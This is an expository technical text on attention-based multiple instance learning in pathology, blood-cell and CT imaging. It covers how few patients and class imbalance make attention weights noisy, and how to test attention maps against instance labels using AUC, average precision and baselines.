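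The gap can be just as wide in pathology. In *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors*, Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a gated ABMIL model on about 3.45 million patches, grouped into 137 positive bags (one per tumour case) and 123 negative bags (one per tumour-free slide). The negative bags came from only 15 cases, so the classes were much less balanced by case than by bag. The validation set was so small that the bag AUC reached its ceiling before training finished, so the researchers chose their settings using the validation loss. A bag AUC at its ceiling could not have shown whether the attention was still improving.

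*Continual Multiple Instance Learning for Hematologic Disease Diagnosis* (Ebrahimi, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) used more than 611,000 images of single white blood cells, 500 for each of 1,221 patient samples. But it had only 34 training patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and 34 with lymphoma.

Splitting slides into smaller bags does not solve the problem. To train a tumour detector, *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* randomly divided each slide into as many as 50 bags of 50 patches, and redrew the bags every training epoch. This gives the network more varied averages to learn from, but all bags from a slide share the same patient, stain and scanner. If each bag inherits the slide's label, some labels will also be wrong. On a slide where 1% of the patches contain tumour, about 61% of random 50-patch bags would contain none.

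Additional instances expose an encoder to more of the variety of cells, and each cell from a healthy sample has a known label. But a thousand more cells from one diseased patient add no new label or patient, so they cannot show whether that patient's unusual cells are a sign of disease or a harmless quirk.

### What learning theory guarantees

In learning theory, the sample size is also the number of bags. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, studied how many labelled bags an algorithm needs to classify new bags almost as well as the best rule of a given kind. They measured the complexity of the instance rules by the VC dimension, the largest number of instances that the rules can label in every possible way. The VC dimension for bags is at most proportional to the VC dimension of the instance rules multiplied by the logarithm of the bag size.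 Going from 10 to 1,000 instances per bag triples the logarithm, so the guarantee requires roughly three times as many bags.

This is encouraging for slides with thousands of patches, because large bags do not make learning infeasible. In this worst-case analysis, however, additional instances still make learning slightly harder and cannot make up for a shortage of bags.

The guarantee covers only errors on bags. Sabato and Tishby give a counterexample for instances, in which every bag contains one positive and one negative instance. All the bags are then positive, so always predicting "positive" gives no bag errors, and no number of bags is enough to tell which instance in a bag is positive. An algorithm can therefore meet the guarantee while ranking instances no better than chance.

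The theory also does not apply directly to ABMIL. It assumes that the rule for combining instance labels into a bag label, such as "at least one positive", is known in advance, whereas ABMIL learns its weights from the data.

### The learning curve for bags of digits

Ilse and colleagues trained ABMIL on bags of handwritten digits, where a bag was positive if it contained a nine. They varied the number of training bags and the average number of digits per bag, and always tested on 1,000 new bags. The table gives the bag AUC of the ungated attention model.

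| Average digits per bag | 50 training bags | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.768 | 0.948 | 0.970 | 0.986 |
| 50 | 0.967 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

With small bags, most of the improvement comes between 50 and 100 training bags. The results also become steadier, and the reported margin of error shrinks from 0.054 with 50 training bags to 0.001 with 500.

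The results in the left-hand column seem to contradict the point about patients. Fifty bags of 100 digits gave a slightly higher AUC (0.996) than 500 bags of 10 (0.986), with about the same total number of digits. On this benchmark, more instances per bag made up for having fewer bag labels.

They could do so because the researchers filled the bags with digits from a large shared collection. The hundred digits in a bag do not share a stain or a body, so each is close to an independent example. Ilse and colleagues also note that one negative bag of 100 provides about 11 known negative examples of each digit from 0 to 8. Sabato and Tishby cite a theorem by Blum and Kalai (1998) that if the instances in a bag are statistically independent, learning from bags is as easy as learning from single instances whose labels are sometimes wrong in one direction. Sabato and Tishby call the independence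 assumption very limiting, and it clearly fails for the cells of one patient. The curve is therefore a poor guide to how many patients a hospital needs.

In these experiments, attention classified bags better than the alternatives tried when there were only 50 training bags of about 10 digits each. Ilse and colleagues concluded that their method was preferable when the training set was small. Max pooling of embeddings, for example, reached 0.713. But these figures are for classifying bags and don't measure how well the weights ranked the nines above the other digits.

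The researchers suggest that the advantage arises because attention filters the encoder's training signal, but this filtering can also make the weights worse. It helps if the early weights are on the nines. If a chance trait has drawn them to other digits, it trains the encoder on the wrong examples.

Later work showed that even the advantage on bags did not depend on attention. Asif and Minhas (2019), in *An embarrassingly simple approach to neural multiple instance classification*, repeated the digit experiment with a similar network but no attention. They scored each bag by its highest-scoring digit and penalised the network whenever a positive bag failed to outscore a negative one by a set margin. With 50 bags, this reached an AUC of 0.876, compared with 0.768 for attention. With 100 bags or more, the two methods scored almost the same.

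A direct test of the scarcity claim would be to train ABMIL on increasing numbers of bags and measure the instance AUC at each size. Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026) came close in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*. They trained several models on 100 to 10,000 artificial bags, but their learning curves show only the bag AUC. They also measured attention on real brain scans, but only with the full dataset of 21,744. As a rough comparison, ABMIL's bag AUC was 0.894 on a subset of 1,149 scans and 0.919 on the full dataset, a small gain for 19 times as many scans. These figures don't show whether the attention improved by more or by less.

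Results from a single small dataset cannot establish that few bags make attention noisy either. *SGPMIL* (2025) reports that ABMIL's attention located relevant patches no better than chance on BRACS, a collection of breast tissue slides with 395 in its official training set. Scarcity could be the cause, but so could the difficulty of the task or the choice of encoder. The argument therefore rests mainly on the probability of coincidences and on how training works. I know of no reason to doubt the direction of the effect, but its size on real samples is uncertain.

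### Piled-up weights and nearly even weights

Unreliable attention can put almost all the weight on a handful of instances in one model and spread it almost equally across instances in another.

Zhang and colleagues found that ABMIL concentrates its attention on a few patches. On three sets of slides, the ten patches with the most attention received more than 85% of the total. This would be right for a slide with only a few tumour patches, but in CAMELYON16, a benchmark of lymph-node slides, 129 of the 155 tumour slides have between 10 and 20,000 cancerous patches. An attention map that highlights only ten patches can therefore miss most of the tumour.

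The softmax can easily produce this pattern. Raising an instance's logit by 1 multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 2.7. For ten patches out of 10,000 to hold 85% of the attention, their logits need to be only 8.6 higher than those of the rest. In *ASMIL*, Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) attribute over-concentration to the exponential in the softmax.

Having few training bags affects which instances get high weights, which the softmax alone does not determine. With few bags, one narrow pattern is often enough to fit all the labels, whether it is a single kind of tumour patch or a coincidence. Once the labels are fitted, the error factor in the gradient is too small for training to raise the weights of other relevant instances. Ye and colleagues note that slide datasets typically have few slides per class and many near-identical tiles, which lets large models memorise spurious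 patterns. They also found that the weights on a slide can keep shifting from one epoch to the next.

Zhang and colleagues link concentration to overfitting more directly. They tracked the entropy of the weights, −Σ a_k log a_k, which is 0 when one instance has all the attention and log K when all K instances share it equally. As they trained ABMIL on one of their datasets, the entropy fell while the loss on validation slides rose. They conclude that over-concentration harms the model's performance on new slides. The correlation alone does not show this, because longer training could sharpen the weights and separately cause overfitting.

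Nearly even weights have a different cause. ABMIL usually starts with small random parameters, so its weights begin almost equal, and they stay that way if the classifier can fit the labels without them, as it nearly always can with few bags. Under equal weights, each bag is the average of its embeddings, a single point in a space of, say, 512 dimensions. A linear classifier in that space can fit any labels on up to 513 points, provided that the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). A dataset of 71 people is far below that limit. The classifier can therefore reduce the training error towards zero while the attention logits hardly change, and the small differences between the weights may depend as much on the random starting parameters as on the cells.

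Regularisation, early stopping and the encoder all affect which pattern appears. On the pathology slides described earlier, ABMIL's attention was almost even. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with the same kind of model, but they used different slides, tasks and image features, so we cannot tell whether the number of slides explains the difference.

The blood-cell complaint fits the piled-up pattern better, because nearly even weights would give healthy cells about as little attention as diseased ones. Comparing the largest weight with the average weight, 1/K, helps distinguish the patterns. In a bag of 200 cells, 1/K is 0.005, so a top weight of 0.006 suggests that the network is still close to plain averaging, while a top weight of 0.4 means that much of the attention is on one cell. Neither pattern proves that the training set was too small. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in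 *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, trained ABMIL on 10,000 artificial bags, but it still classified new bags no better than mean pooling, and its attention was close to chance.

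## What class imbalance adds

The blood-cell study had 33 healthy people but only three with thalassaemia. Kazeminia and colleagues wrote that a remedy for the noisy attention would have to account for data imbalance as well as the variety of diseased cells. Imbalance affects attention because a network learns from each bag in proportion to its error on that bag, and the errors depend on how common each class is.

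### How one positive bag outweighs one negative bag

In a training set of 100 bags, 5 of them positive, an untrained network gives every bag a probability of about 0.5. This is about 0.5 too high for each negative bag and 0.5 too low for each positive one. The errors add up to about 47.5 for the 95 negative bags and 2.5 for the 5 positive bags. Early training therefore lowers the probability of every bag, largely through the constant b.

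This phase ends when the network predicts the base rate, 0.05, for every bag. Each positive bag then has an error of 0.95 and each negative bag an error of 0.05, so the five positive bags and the 95 negative bags each have a total error of 4.75. One positive bag therefore contributes 19 times as much to the training signal as one negative bag. Half of the signal comes from only five bags and reflects any accidental traits they have.

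Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, found both effects in ordinary classifiers, which have no bags. With 60 majority examples for every minority example, the network classified the whole majority class correctly within one pass through the data, while its accuracy on the minority class fell to zero. They also showed that, where training settles, a minority example's gradient is larger than a majority example's by a factor of about the imbalance ratio.

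The extra negative bags do no harm in themselves. In a balanced set of N bags, the typical strength of an irrelevant trait is 1/√N relative to a real sign of disease, as described earlier. Once the network predicts the base rate, the same rule holds for unequal classes if we replace N with a balanced equivalent, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative bags:

balanced equivalent = 4 n₊ n₋ / (n₊ + n₋)

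| Positive bags | Negative bags | Balanced equivalent | Typical strength of an irrelevant trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 32% |
| 5 | 95 | 19 | 23% |
| 5 | 995 | 19.9 | 22% |

Adding 90 negative bags to a balanced set of ten reduces the noise, so discarding negative bags to even out the classes would be a mistake. But with only five positive bags, a dataset can never be equivalent to a balanced one of more than 20 bags, however many negative bags are added. A dataset of 1,000 bags, five of them positive, may therefore be little better than a balanced one of 20.

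Negative bags could help more than they do in ABMIL. Under the standard assumption, a trait found in any healthy sample cannot be a sure sign of disease, so 95 healthy samples would rule out nearly every accidental trait. ABMIL does not have this rule built in and only compares how often traits occur in each class. Some training methods, however, use the plentiful negative bags to model normal cells.

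### What three patients have in common

With several classes, the rarest one may have very few patients. If there are again 512 irrelevant traits, each present in a given person with probability 1/2, all n patients in a class share an average of 512 × (1/2)^n of them by chance. Threefold cross-validation leaves only about two-thirds of the patients for training. The table assumes that all samples from one person stay in the same fold.

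| Class | Patients | Traits shared by all | Patients left for training | Traits shared by all of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalassaemia | 3 | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| Hereditary xerocytosis | 9 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Sickle cell disease | 13 | 0.06 | 8 or 9 | 2 or 1 |

Each of the 64 traits also occurs in about half of the people in the other classes, so no single trait identifies thalassaemia. But a linear classifier can add the traits up. The three thalassaemia patients each have all 64, while the other 68 people have an average of 32, with a standard deviation of 4, so the total separates the two groups by a wide margin.

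A new thalassaemia patient would also have only about 32 of the traits, so a classifier that relied on the total would probably miss the disease. Its attention would also be worse, because any weight it gave to cells with these traits would leave less for the diseased cells.

### One set of weights for every class

The standard attention model for several classes, as Chraki and colleagues describe it, computes only one weight per instance. It pools the embeddings once, and the classifier computes the scores for all classes from the same pooled vector. A cell that matters only for thalassaemia therefore gets its weight from an attention network shared with the four other classes.

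In the two-class example, the rare class supplied half of the signal. With five classes, its share can be much smaller. If the network predicts the base rates, a class with n of the N bags has a total error of n(1 − n/N) on its own label. For the blood-cell data, this gives:

| Class | Image sets | Total error | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 181 | 118 | 31% |
| Sickle cell disease | 170 | 115 | 30% |
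| Hereditary spherocytosis | 89 | 74 | 19% |
| Hereditary xerocytosis | 56 | 50 | 13% |
| Thalassaemia | 25 | 24 | 6% |

The common classes have most of the influence over what the attention network learns before the training signal fades, although the network could in principle learn to give high logits to the diseased cells of every class.

Suppose a thalassaemia sample has 10 diseased cells, 5 healthy cells that slightly resemble sickle cells and 185 ordinary ones. The shared attention network has learned mainly from sickle cell disease, so it gives the lookalikes a logit of 3 and all other cells a logit of 0. The five lookalikes then hold 34% of the attention and the ten diseased cells only 3.4%. The diagnosis may still be right if the class vector is large enough, but the attention map would highlight the wrong cells.

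CLAM, a widely used pathology model introduced by Lu, Williamson and colleagues (2020) in *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images*, computes a separate set of attention weights for each class. All classes share the first layers of the attention network, which then splits into one branch per class. Each branch has its own final attention vector of 256 numbers, pooled embedding and classifier. If a thalassaemia branch gave each diseased cell in the example a logit of 3 and every other cell 0, the diseased cells would receive 51% of the branch's attention.

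With separate branches, the errors in the thalassaemia branch add up to 24 for the thalassaemia samples and 24 for all the others combined, as in the two-class example. Common diseases no longer dominate the branch, but half of its signal now comes from three people and their accidental traits. With shared attention, a rare class can benefit from what the network learned on the common ones if diseased cells look alike across disorders. Separate branches lose part of this benefit.

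CLAM, a method by Lu and colleagues, reduces the harm from class imbalance by using slides of the other classes as counterexamples. If cancer subtypes never occur together on a slide, the eight patches with the most attention in the wrong subtype's branch must be false positives, so CLAM trains that branch to treat them as negative examples. This helps a rare class's branch reject misleading patches that also occur on slides of common classes, but not a misleading trait that occurs only in the rare class's patients. The assumption that classes never occur together also fails for tumour detection, because a tumour slide also contains normal tissue.

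CLAM's average AUC across three kidney cancer subtypes was 0.991. The rarest subtype, chromophobe, had 111 slides from 99 patients, while clear cell cancer had 489 slides from 483 patients. With a quarter of the training cases, which would include about 20 chromophobe patients, the AUC was still above 0.94. But the expected number of traits that 20 patients share by chance is only 0.0005, so we can learn little from this result about a class with three patients. The researchers judged the heatmaps by eye on example slides. They mainly compared CLAM with max pooling, and that comparison does not isolate the effect of separate branches.

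A CLAM heatmap shows the attention weights from the predicted class's branch. If the network mistakes a rare subtype for a common one, the doctor sees the evidence for the common subtype and may never see the patches that supported the correct one.

### Reweighting and oversampling

The usual remedy for class imbalance is to make bags from rare classes count more in training, either by scaling up their loss (reweighting) or by sampling them more often (oversampling). CLAM uses oversampling, drawing each slide with a probability inversely proportional to the frequency of its class.

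With two classes, reweighting does not change the size of a positive bag's gradient relative to a negative bag's. If each of the five positive bags counts 19 times, the network settles at a probability of 0.5 before it learns to distinguish the classes. A positive bag then contributes a gradient of 19 × 0.5 = 9.5 and a negative bag 0.5, so the ratio is 19 to 1, as it was without the weights. Reweighting removes the early phase in which the network predicts negative for every bag, and it makes the overall gradient larger, but the five positive bags still supply half of it.

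When several classes share one attention network, reweighting does change how much of the training signal comes from each class. In the blood-cell example, it would raise thalassaemia's share from 6% to 20%. The network would then be less likely to overlook thalassaemia cells, but more likely to learn features peculiar to three patients.

Oversampling has a further advantage when the network trains on small batches. If each step uses 20 of the 100 bags, about a third of the steps include no positive bag. Francazi and colleagues found that equalising the size of each class's gradient did not prevent the early collapse in minority accuracy, because the direction of a gradient computed from very few examples is also noisy. Batches with equal numbers from each class prevented the collapse in all their experiments.

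But this removes only the noise from drawing batches. By the same theory, the noise in a class's gradient is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples from that class. Nineteen copies of each of five positive bags make 95 bags, but n is still 5 because each copy has the same quirks as its original. Raswa, Lu and Wang (2024), in *Attention-Guided Prototype Mixing*, warn that plain duplication can worsen overfitting for this reason.

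Their alternative is to paste the most-attended patches from tumour slides into bags from normal slides and mix the labels in proportion. The mixing starts only after about ten passes through the data, once the model's performance is stable. It puts tumour patches in new surroundings, which could break some accidental associations. But if the attention is wrong, it would spread irrelevant patches through bags labelled as partly tumour.

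The clearest gain from oversampling in attention-based models comes from a study of lung scans. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Lung cancer diagnosis using deep attention‐based multiple instance learning and radiomics*, treated each patient as a bag of lung nodules. Of their 110 patients, 82 had cancer and 28 did not, so the negative class was the minority. They created 60 artificial cancer-free patients by drawing nodules at random from the real cancer-free patients in the training data. Over 20 repetitions of fivefold cross-validation, this oversampling raised the mean AUC from 0.696 to 0.842.

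The gain is large, and a shift in the decision threshold cannot explain it, because the AUC does not depend on a threshold. The artificial bags also worked better than copies. A bag of harmless nodules is correctly labelled cancer-free whichever patients they come from, so nodules from different patients can be mixed, which breaks up the combinations peculiar to one person. The method is less useful when the positive class is rare. Chen and colleagues suggest adding harmless nodules to real cancer bags, which keeps the label correct but adds no new examples of cancer.

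The network trains on no new patients in either case. The researchers point out that oversampling also amplifies mistakes in the labels. If a patient labeled cancer-free actually had cancer, the malignant nodule could appear in many artificial bags labeled cancer-free.

The experiment also did not test whether oversampling improved the attention. One radiologist, a co-author, looked at the weights for some sample patients and agreed with them. Chen and colleagues call for a large-scale evaluation of how reliable and reproducible the attention is.

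### Results on imbalanced slides

More recent work has the same gap. Ling, Ping and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multimodal Distillation-Driven Ensemble Learning for Long-Tailed Histopathology Whole Slide Images Analysis* that models trained on imbalanced slides give too little attention to the key patches of rare classes. Their evidence is the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's slides that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. They trained on imbalanced data and tested on balanced data. The largest class had 35 times as many slides as the smallest in the lymph-node training set and 17 times as many in the prostate training set.

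| Model | Lymph node, common classes | Lymph node, rare classes | Prostate, common classes | Prostate, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 48.5 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 58.8 |
| ABMIL | 64.4 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 50.5 |
| CLAM | 63.7 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 52.5 |
| ABMIL with the new training method | 65.2 | 17.6 | 79.3 | 59.4 |

Misplaced attention cannot fully explain the results on the lymph-node slides, because mean pooling, which doesn't use attention, also scored zero on the rare classes. The prostate results fit better with the argument that attention learned from the common classes hides the rare ones, since mean pooling beat ABMIL by 8.3 points on the rare classes but by only 0.3 on the common ones. However, overfitting by the attention network's extra parameters could produce the same pattern.

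The new method trains on the original set of slides and a rebalanced set in parallel, and uses text descriptions of the classes to guide pooling. It improved results for the rare classes on both datasets, but F1 scores don't measure whether it moved attention to the right patches.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Patient Pseudo Bags Generation and Curriculum Contrastive Learning for Imbalanced Multiclassification*, divide slides into smaller bags and combine bags from different patients with the same diagnosis. Across three tasks, their F1 score averaged 4.39 points above the second-best method's. The evidence about attention is again visual, consisting of heatmaps of five selected slides. Ye and colleagues did measure how attention shifts during training, but all their slide datasets were imbalanced, so they had no balanced set for comparison.

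No published study appears to vary the class proportions and measure the instance AUC separately for rare and common classes. Such a study would need to vary the number of rare-class patients and the number of other patients independently. If the arithmetic above is right, adding rare-class patients should markedly improve attention for the rare class, but adding other patients should hardly improve it once they are in a large majority.

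## Testing attention against known instance labels

As Chraki and colleagues note, most histopathology datasets have no labels for individual patches, which helps explain why few studies report the instance AUC. But testing needs far fewer labels than training. Once a specialist has labelled the cells of a few dozen patients, a developer can check whether the weights rank diseased cells above healthy ones, and whether they do so better than a rule that ignores the images.

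### Computing the instance AUC

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, set aside some positive bags from patients who appear nowhere else in the data. Do not use these bags to choose settings or to decide when training stops.
2. Ask a specialist to label the instances in these bags without seeing the attention weights.
3. Within each bag, pair every positive instance with every negative one. The instance AUC is the share of pairs in which the positive instance has the higher weight, and a tie counts as half.
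4. Average the AUC over the bags.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for baselines that ignore the images, such as equal weights.

Suppose a bag has two diseased cells, with weights of 0.30 and 0.10, and four healthy cells, with weights of 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. Pairing each diseased cell with each healthy cell gives eight pairs. The diseased cell at 0.30 outranks all four healthy cells, while the one at 0.10 outranks only the cell at 0.08. The instance AUC is therefore 5/8, or 0.625. Equal weights would tie every pair and give an AUC of 0.5.

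The specialist should label the cells without seeing the attention weights, because agreeing with an attention map is easier than finding the diseased cells independently. The radiologist in the lung-nodule study looked at the weights and agreed with them, which is a much weaker test. If a bag has too many cells to label, the specialist can label a random sample. Labelling only the high-attention cells would never reveal a diseased cell with a low attention weight.

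Ranking the cells of all patients in one list would also be misleading, because each weight is relative to the others in its bag. Within one bag, weights and logits give the same ranking, because the softmax preserves their order.

### When positives are rare

Suppose a slide has 1,000 patches, ten of which contain tumour. Fifty healthy patches have the highest weights, followed by the ten tumour patches and then the other 940 healthy patches. The instance AUC is 940/990, or about 0.95, but a doctor who looked at the top 50 patches would see no tumour.

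Average precision, a common estimate of the area under the precision–recall curve, shows this. It goes down the ranking from the top, records at each positive instance the share of instances so far that are positive, and averages these shares. The slide's average precision is only 0.10. In the six-cell bag, the diseased cells rank first and fifth, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/5)/2 = 0.70.

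McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that precision–recall measures are not better than AUC simply because positives are rare, although many researchers believe they are. The measures differ in how they weight ranking mistakes. If a negative instance ranks just above a positive one, swapping the two raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it raises the precision–recall score more near the top.

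The choice between average precision and AUC depends on how a doctor will use the attention map. Average precision suits someone who will look at only the ten highest-weighted patches, while AUC is better for a map that should show all of the tumour, because average precision gives little credit for raising a low-ranked tumour patch. Average precision also needs to be reported with its baseline, since equal weights score roughly the share of positive instances, which varies between datasets.

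### What a rescaled heatmap hides

Both measures depend only on the order of the weights, so neither shows how even the weights are. Heatmaps rescaled like those of Ilse and colleagues hide this too. The formula is:

a′_k = (a_k − min) / (max − min)

Min-max scaling turns five patch weights of 0.202, 0.201, 0.200, 0.199 and 0.198 into 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The top patch has only 2% more weight than the bottom one, but the map shows the top patch at full brightness and the bottom one in black. A healthy sample also gets a patch at full brightness unless all its weights are equal.

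Two recent papers continue this practice. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescales each slide's heatmap to the range from 0 to 1, though it presents the heatmaps as qualitative evidence reviewed by pathologists, not as validation. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) also normalises its maps for display.

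A fairer map would show each weight relative to the bag's average, which is K·a_k for a bag of K instances, and use the same colour scale for every patient. The five patches would then range from 0.99 to 1.01 and look equally bright.

Attention correctness, the share of a bag's attention that falls on positive instances, is worth reporting beside the AUC. It is 0.40 in the six-cell bag, compared with 0.33 for equal weights. The two measures can rank models differently. In their benchmark of brain scans, Harvey and colleagues found that TransMIL was better than ABMIL at ranking slices with bleeding above those without, with an instance AUC of 0.792 against 0.736. But TransMIL put only 43.5% of its attention on the slices with bleeding, compared with 54.7% for ABMIL and 35.9% for equal weights.

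### Negative bags

A negative bag, such as a healthy sample, has no positive instances to compare with its negative ones, so its instance AUC is undefined. Ilse and colleagues described ideal weights only for positive bags. In *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, Harvey and colleagues call the right attention for a negative bag an open problem.

The correct attention weights for a healthy sample could be equal, since no cell in it is more diseased than another. They could also be highest on the cells that look most like disease, so that a doctor can check the likeliest false alarms. Training on negative bags instead shifts weight towards the healthiest-looking cells, as the gradient formula showed. Until researchers agree on which weights are correct, a good instance AUC is no evidence about the quality of attention maps for healthy people, who may be most of the patients a clinic sees.

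### Eight positive patients

A small hospital may have only eight positive patients for testing. Suppose their instance AUCs are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.35. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the usual 95% confidence interval is 0.70 ± 2.36 × 0.22/√8, or from 0.52 to 0.88. The attention probably ranks instances better than chance, but it could be anything from nearly useless to very good.

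Labelling more cells per patient would barely narrow the interval if most of the spread comes from differences between patients. An interval of ±0.05 would take about 75 patients.

Comparing attention with a baseline within each patient is more efficient, because a difficult patient often lowers both scores. With only eight patients, however, the result is convincing only if the same method wins in all eight. If the two were equally good, one or the other would win in all eight patients 0.8% of the time, but in at least seven 7% of the time.

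### CT scans with a label for every slice

Harvey and colleagues ran this kind of test on a much larger scale. They used three public collections of CT scans, with more than 4 million slices in total, in which radiologists had labelled every slice. The collections cover bleeding in the head (21,744 scans), blood clots in the lungs (7,279) and abdominal injuries (4,711). They used two-thirds of the scans for training, kept each patient in only one part of the data, and repeated everything on three random splits.

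The researchers used only scan labels to train the models and choose their settings. A frozen encoder, pretrained on everyday photographs, turned each slice into 768 numbers. Training changed only the pooling and a linear classifier.

The baseline was a bell curve centred on the middle slice of the scan. It has the same shape for every patient and uses nothing from the images except the number of slices. The researchers also estimated a ceiling by training a classifier on the slice labels. For each slice, its input is the frozen embeddings of a window of neighbouring slices (35 on chest CT), so its score indicates how much information the embeddings contain about the disease's location.

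The table gives the results without any added regularisation, including those for a set of artificial bags.

| Measure | Head CT | Chest CT | Abdomen CT | Artificial bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance AUC, ABMIL | 0.736 | 0.558 | 0.526 | 0.546 |
| Instance AUC, TransMIL | 0.792 | 0.585 | 0.579 | 0.593 |
| Instance AUC, centred curve | 0.850 | 0.780 | 0.573 | 0.689 |
| Instance AUC, ceiling | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.717 | 0.884 |
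| Bag AUC, ABMIL | 0.919 | 0.664 | 0.639 | 0.751 |
| Bag AUC, mean pooling | 0.920 | 0.669 | 0.625 | 0.752 |
| Bag AUC, ceiling | 0.927 | 0.700 | 0.776 | 0.810 |

On chest CT, ABMIL's attention covers only 16% of the distance between chance and the ceiling, while a curve that ignores the images covers 75%. The baseline matters on head CT, where an instance AUC of 0.736 seems good compared with chance (0.5) but poor compared with 0.850. A learned model matches the curve only on the abdominal scans, where even the ceiling is low.

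The curve does well because disease is more often visible in the middle slices than at the ends. ABMIL's formula doesn't include slice position, so the model can learn about position only from what the slices look like. When Harvey and colleagues added a regulariser that pulls attention towards a bell shape, the models beat the fixed curve on all three CT collections.

Cells in a blood sample have no such order, so a blood laboratory would need a different baseline. Ranking cells by size or darkness would be reasonable. This baseline does use the images, but if it performs as well as the attention weights, the network has learned little about disease beyond what simple measurements can capture.

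The bag ceiling shows how little the classifier could gain from better attention. To estimate it, the researchers averaged the embeddings of only the slices that radiologists had marked as positive. Negative scans have no such slices, so the researchers gave each one the slice pattern of a random positive scan. Averaging all the slices of a negative scan would have let the classifier tell the classes apart by the dark slices at either end. This near-ideal attention raised the bag AUC from 0.919 to only 0.927 on head CT and from 0.664 to 0.700 on chest CT, so training on bag labels could do little to reward a model for finding the right slices. The gap is wider on the abdominal scans, but Harvey and colleagues suspect that they overestimated that ceiling, partly because some scans leave out part of an organ.

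### Near chance with 10,000 training bags

A shortage of bags is unlikely to explain the chest results, since training used about 1,470 positive scans. It is even less likely to explain the results on the artificial bags, since training used 10,000 of them, half positive. Each artificial bag has 20 to 60 instances, and each instance is a list of 768 random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Positive bags differ only in that the first number has a mean of 0.5 in a run of 12 neighbouring instances.

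The real signal shifts the average of a bag of 40 instances by 12 × 0.5/40 = 0.15. Chance differences are negligible by comparison, because with 10,000 bags the average of an irrelevant feature typically differs between the classes by only 0.003. Yet ABMIL's instance AUC was 0.546, compared with 0.884 for the best possible ranking, which Harvey and colleagues derived from the known rules of the data.

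Weak signal and missing information about position explain most of the gap. When instances are scored only on their own numbers, a positive instance outranks a negative one with probability Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.64, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. ABMIL scores each instance separately, so no amount of data could raise its expected AUC above 0.64. Reaching 0.884 requires using the fact that positive instances are next to each other. Even the centred curve, which doesn't use the numbers at all, scores above 0.64, because a run of 12 is more likely to cover the middle of a bag than its ends.

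ABMIL also fell short of 0.64. The bag scores suggest this is because attention added nothing to plain averaging, which can reach a bag AUC of about 0.75 on its own. Averaging does this well because the shift of 0.15 is about as large as the random variation in the average of 40 instances (0.16).

A model that can compare neighbours does not necessarily learn to do so. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2025) used a stronger signal, a run of three instances shifted by 2. TransMIL's bag AUC stayed at least 0.03 below the best possible at every training size up to 10,000 bags. The same network came close to the best possible score when the researchers set its parameters by hand instead of training them.

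Attention matches instance labels better when single instances carry a clear signal. In *Multiple Instance Learning: Attention to Instance Classification*, Baručić and Kybic (2025) report an instance AUC of 0.888 for ABMIL on the CAMELYON16 lymph-node slides, compared with 0.947 for a classifier trained on patch labels. When they removed healthy patches from the tumour slides to increase the proportion of tumour in each bag, ABMIL's bag AUC rose but its instance AUC fell, perhaps because plain averaging works well when most of a bag is positive.

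Baručić and Kybic also measured instance AUC with different numbers of training bags, which is close to a direct test of the scarcity claim. But they do not state whether they ranked ABMIL's instances by attention weight or by the classifier's output, so their figures may not describe the attention weights.

A hospital with noisy attention maps should therefore not assume that more patients will fix them.

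### Building bags with known positives

Developers who have no instance labels can build artificial bags from items that already have labels. In *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, Peng and Zhang (2019) did this with four collections of digits, photographs and newsgroup posts. They treated half of the classes in each collection as positive, then drew 3,000 positive and 3,000 negative training bags of one to nine items.

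A blood laboratory could do the same with a collection of labelled single cells, matching the number of patients, the cells per sample and the share of diseased cells in its own data. It could train the model first on 70 bags and then on 700. If the instance AUC rises sharply, a shortage of training bags is a likely cause of the noise. If it stays near 0.5, the cells may be too hard to tell apart, or the model may lack an assumption it needs.

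Bags of independently drawn cells are easier than real ones, because they lack the quirks that all the cells of one patient share. Adding labelled diseased cells to samples from half the healthy patients would preserve those quirks. But if the added cells came from another laboratory, the network could learn to recognise that laboratory's stain instead of the disease.

Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024) altered real slides instead in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*. They drew red pen lines on some tiles of tumour slides, blurred tiles or printed words on them, then trained ABMIL. On test slides where the alteration changed the prediction, they checked whether altered tiles were more common among the 20% of tiles with the most attention than on the whole slide. As they altered more tiles, attention generally moved towards the altered ones,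 though the effect depended on the type of alteration.

This test is easy to pass. If half of a slide's tiles have a pen line, a share of 51% among the tiles with the highest attention is enough. A red line is also much easier to detect than a slightly misshapen cell, so a failure would be more informative than a pass.

### Unit tests

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, use synthetic bags to check whether a model satisfies the standard assumption. They call these checks algorithmic unit tests, after the small tests programmers run on software.

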